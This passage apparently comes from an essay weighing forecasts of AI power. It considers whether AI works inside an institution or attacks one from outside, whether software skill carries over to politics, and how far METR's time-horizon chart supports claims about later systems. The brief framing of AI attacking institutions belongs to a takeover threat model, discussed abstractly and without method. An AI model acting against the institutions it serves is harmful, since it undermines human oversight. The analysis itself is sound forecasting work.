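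The answer also depends on whether AI is acting inside an institution or attacking one from outside, and on how far skill with software carries over to politics. If an ordinary government office ran for a year on agents with a handful of supervisors, the argument that unreliability keeps officials necessary would be much weaker. If agents' time horizons on software tasks kept doubling but they got no better at contests against human opponents, METR's chart would give much less support to the forecasts about later systems.
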